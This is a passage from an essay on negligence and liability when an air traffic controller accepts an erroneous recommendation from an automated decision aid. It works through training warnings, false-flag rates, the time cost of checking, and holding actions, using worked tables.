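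A substitution test would probably support the controller too, since most colleagues who had not heard of the delay would accept the same descent.

Fault would then depend on who knew about the delay. If the manufacturer knew and left it out of the manual, it should bear most of the fault. If the manual explained the delay but the service provider never passed this on, the provider should bear more of it. In the United States, an injured passenger could have trouble recovering from the government, because the controller was not negligent and a court might treat the content of the training as a policy choice.

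An earlier radio call from C's pilot could reverse the result. If the pilot had already told the controller that the aircraft was climbing to 35,000 feet, the controller would have had the correct clearance, and any qualified controller should then have rejected the descent, with or without training on the tool. A log showing that the controller had corrected the same error the week before would have a similar effect.

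### One slide, then 400 correct recommendations

In the hardest version, the display again shows no mark. A slide in the training course read, "Clearances from neighbouring sectors may be out of date." The controller signed for it, started using the tool, and then received 400 correct recommendations in a row.

The prosecutor will argue that the controller knew about the exact weakness that caused the occurrence. The defence will answer that the slide did not explain when a clearance was likely to be out of date or what to do about it. The defence has the better argument. If half the aircraft in the sector come from neighbouring sectors, the controller cannot phone about every one of them, and the warning gives little help in choosing which to check.

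The 400 correct recommendations are weaker evidence of the tool's reliability than they seem. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 67 per cent chance that 400 in a row will be right. Even if one in 150 were wrong, the chance would be about 7 per cent. At 60 recommendations an hour, a controller would see 400 in less than seven hours. If only three of them depended on a late clearance, the controller had almost no evidence about how the tool performs in that situation.

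But the run of correct recommendations helps explain the controller's behaviour, since the Australian experiments suggest that people easily miss the first failure of an aid they have come to rely on. One slide was unlikely to keep the controller alert through hundreds of good recommendations.

A more useful slide would probably reverse the finding. Suppose it read, "Do not accept a descent towards a climbing aircraft that has not yet called you." A controller can apply that rule in two seconds, and it covers this case exactly, since C was still on the neighbouring frequency. A controller who had learned it and accepted the descent anyway would probably be negligent. Also, if eight out of ten colleagues with the original slide turned A in a replay instead of descending it, the controller could no longer argue that the slide was useless.

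### What a duty to check would cost

Checking every recommendation thoroughly to prevent an occurrence like this would take controllers considerable time. At 60 recommendations an hour, a 10-second check of each would take 10 minutes of every hour.

Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. The check raises a doubt, or "flag", about 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations but also about 5 per cent of the right ones. These rates are assumptions, which a service provider would have to measure for its own tool. For 100,000 recommendations, they give these results:

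| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Right** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,065 | 94,935 | 100,000 |

The check is useful, because only about one unflagged recommendation in 3,200 is wrong. But the controller spends about four hours checking for each wrong recommendation flagged. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a possible collision, but a service provider that wants controllers to spend it has to reduce traffic or add staff. If it does neither, a court should hesitate to treat every skipped check as negligence.

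With better information, the duty takes much less time. If the amber mark appears on one recommendation in ten, checking only the marked ones takes one minute an hour. This is another reason to expect more of the controller whose display had the mark. Checking only marked recommendations would miss errors with other causes, so controllers would still need to look quickly at the nearby traffic for every recommendation.

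### What to do about a flag

Only 70 of the 5,065 flagged recommendations are wrong, which is about 1.4 per cent, or one in 72. The share is low even though the check catches 70 per cent of errors, because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones that flagging even a small share of them produces thousands of false flags. The controller would see about three flags an hour, almost all of them false.

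If the controller overrides every flagged recommendation, they discard 4,995 good solutions to avoid 70 bad ones. They then have to find 5,065 replacements, often in a hurry, and some of those will be unsafe too. If more than about one in 72 replacements is unsafe, the controller would do better to accept every recommendation without checking.

It is usually better to check a different source of information first. In the invented case, rereading C's label would be useless because it contains the same old clearance, but phoning the neighbouring controller would settle the matter. Suppose such a check takes 15 seconds, confirms 90 per cent of the genuine flags, and clears 95 per cent of the false ones. About 313 recommendations remain in doubt, and 63 of them, or one in five, are wrong, which is a good enough reason to override.

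The next table compares the number of unsafe instructions per 100,000 recommendations, depending on how often the controller's own replacements are unsafe.

| What the controller does | One replacement in 500 unsafe | One replacement in 50 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything without checking | 100 | 100 |
| Checks, and overrides every flagged recommendation | 40 | 131 |
| Checks, looks again, and overrides only if the doubt remains | 38 | 43 |

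Looking again works only slightly better than overriding every flag if the controller's own solutions are very safe, but far better if hurried solutions are often unsafe. It takes only about 46 seconds an hour.

If there is no time for a second look, the controller needs a holding action, a simple instruction that keeps the aircraft safe while the controller finds out more. The controller could leave A at 35,000 feet and turn it to pass behind B. At its present rate of climb, C would still be more than 1,500 feet below A when it crossed A's original track, whichever clearance was correct. The controller could then phone the neighbouring sector. Doing nothing would not be a holding action, because A and B would still be in conflict.

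Pilots already treat warnings in a similar way. Before a resolution advisory, TCAS usually gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to nearby traffic. Crews on short and medium-haul flights receive about 215 traffic advisories for every resolution advisory, according to Eurocontrol. They respond to a traffic advisory by looking for the other aircraft and preparing to act, and begin an avoiding manoeuvre only if a resolution advisory follows.

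If the recording shows that the controller hesitated before accepting a recommendation, a prosecutor can argue that the controller recognised the danger and went ahead. But at the rates above, 71 out of 72 such doubts would have been unfounded, so the court should ask what the controller did about the doubt. A controller who phoned the neighbouring sector and received a wrong answer took reasonable care, while one who had 30 seconds left and did nothing probably did not.
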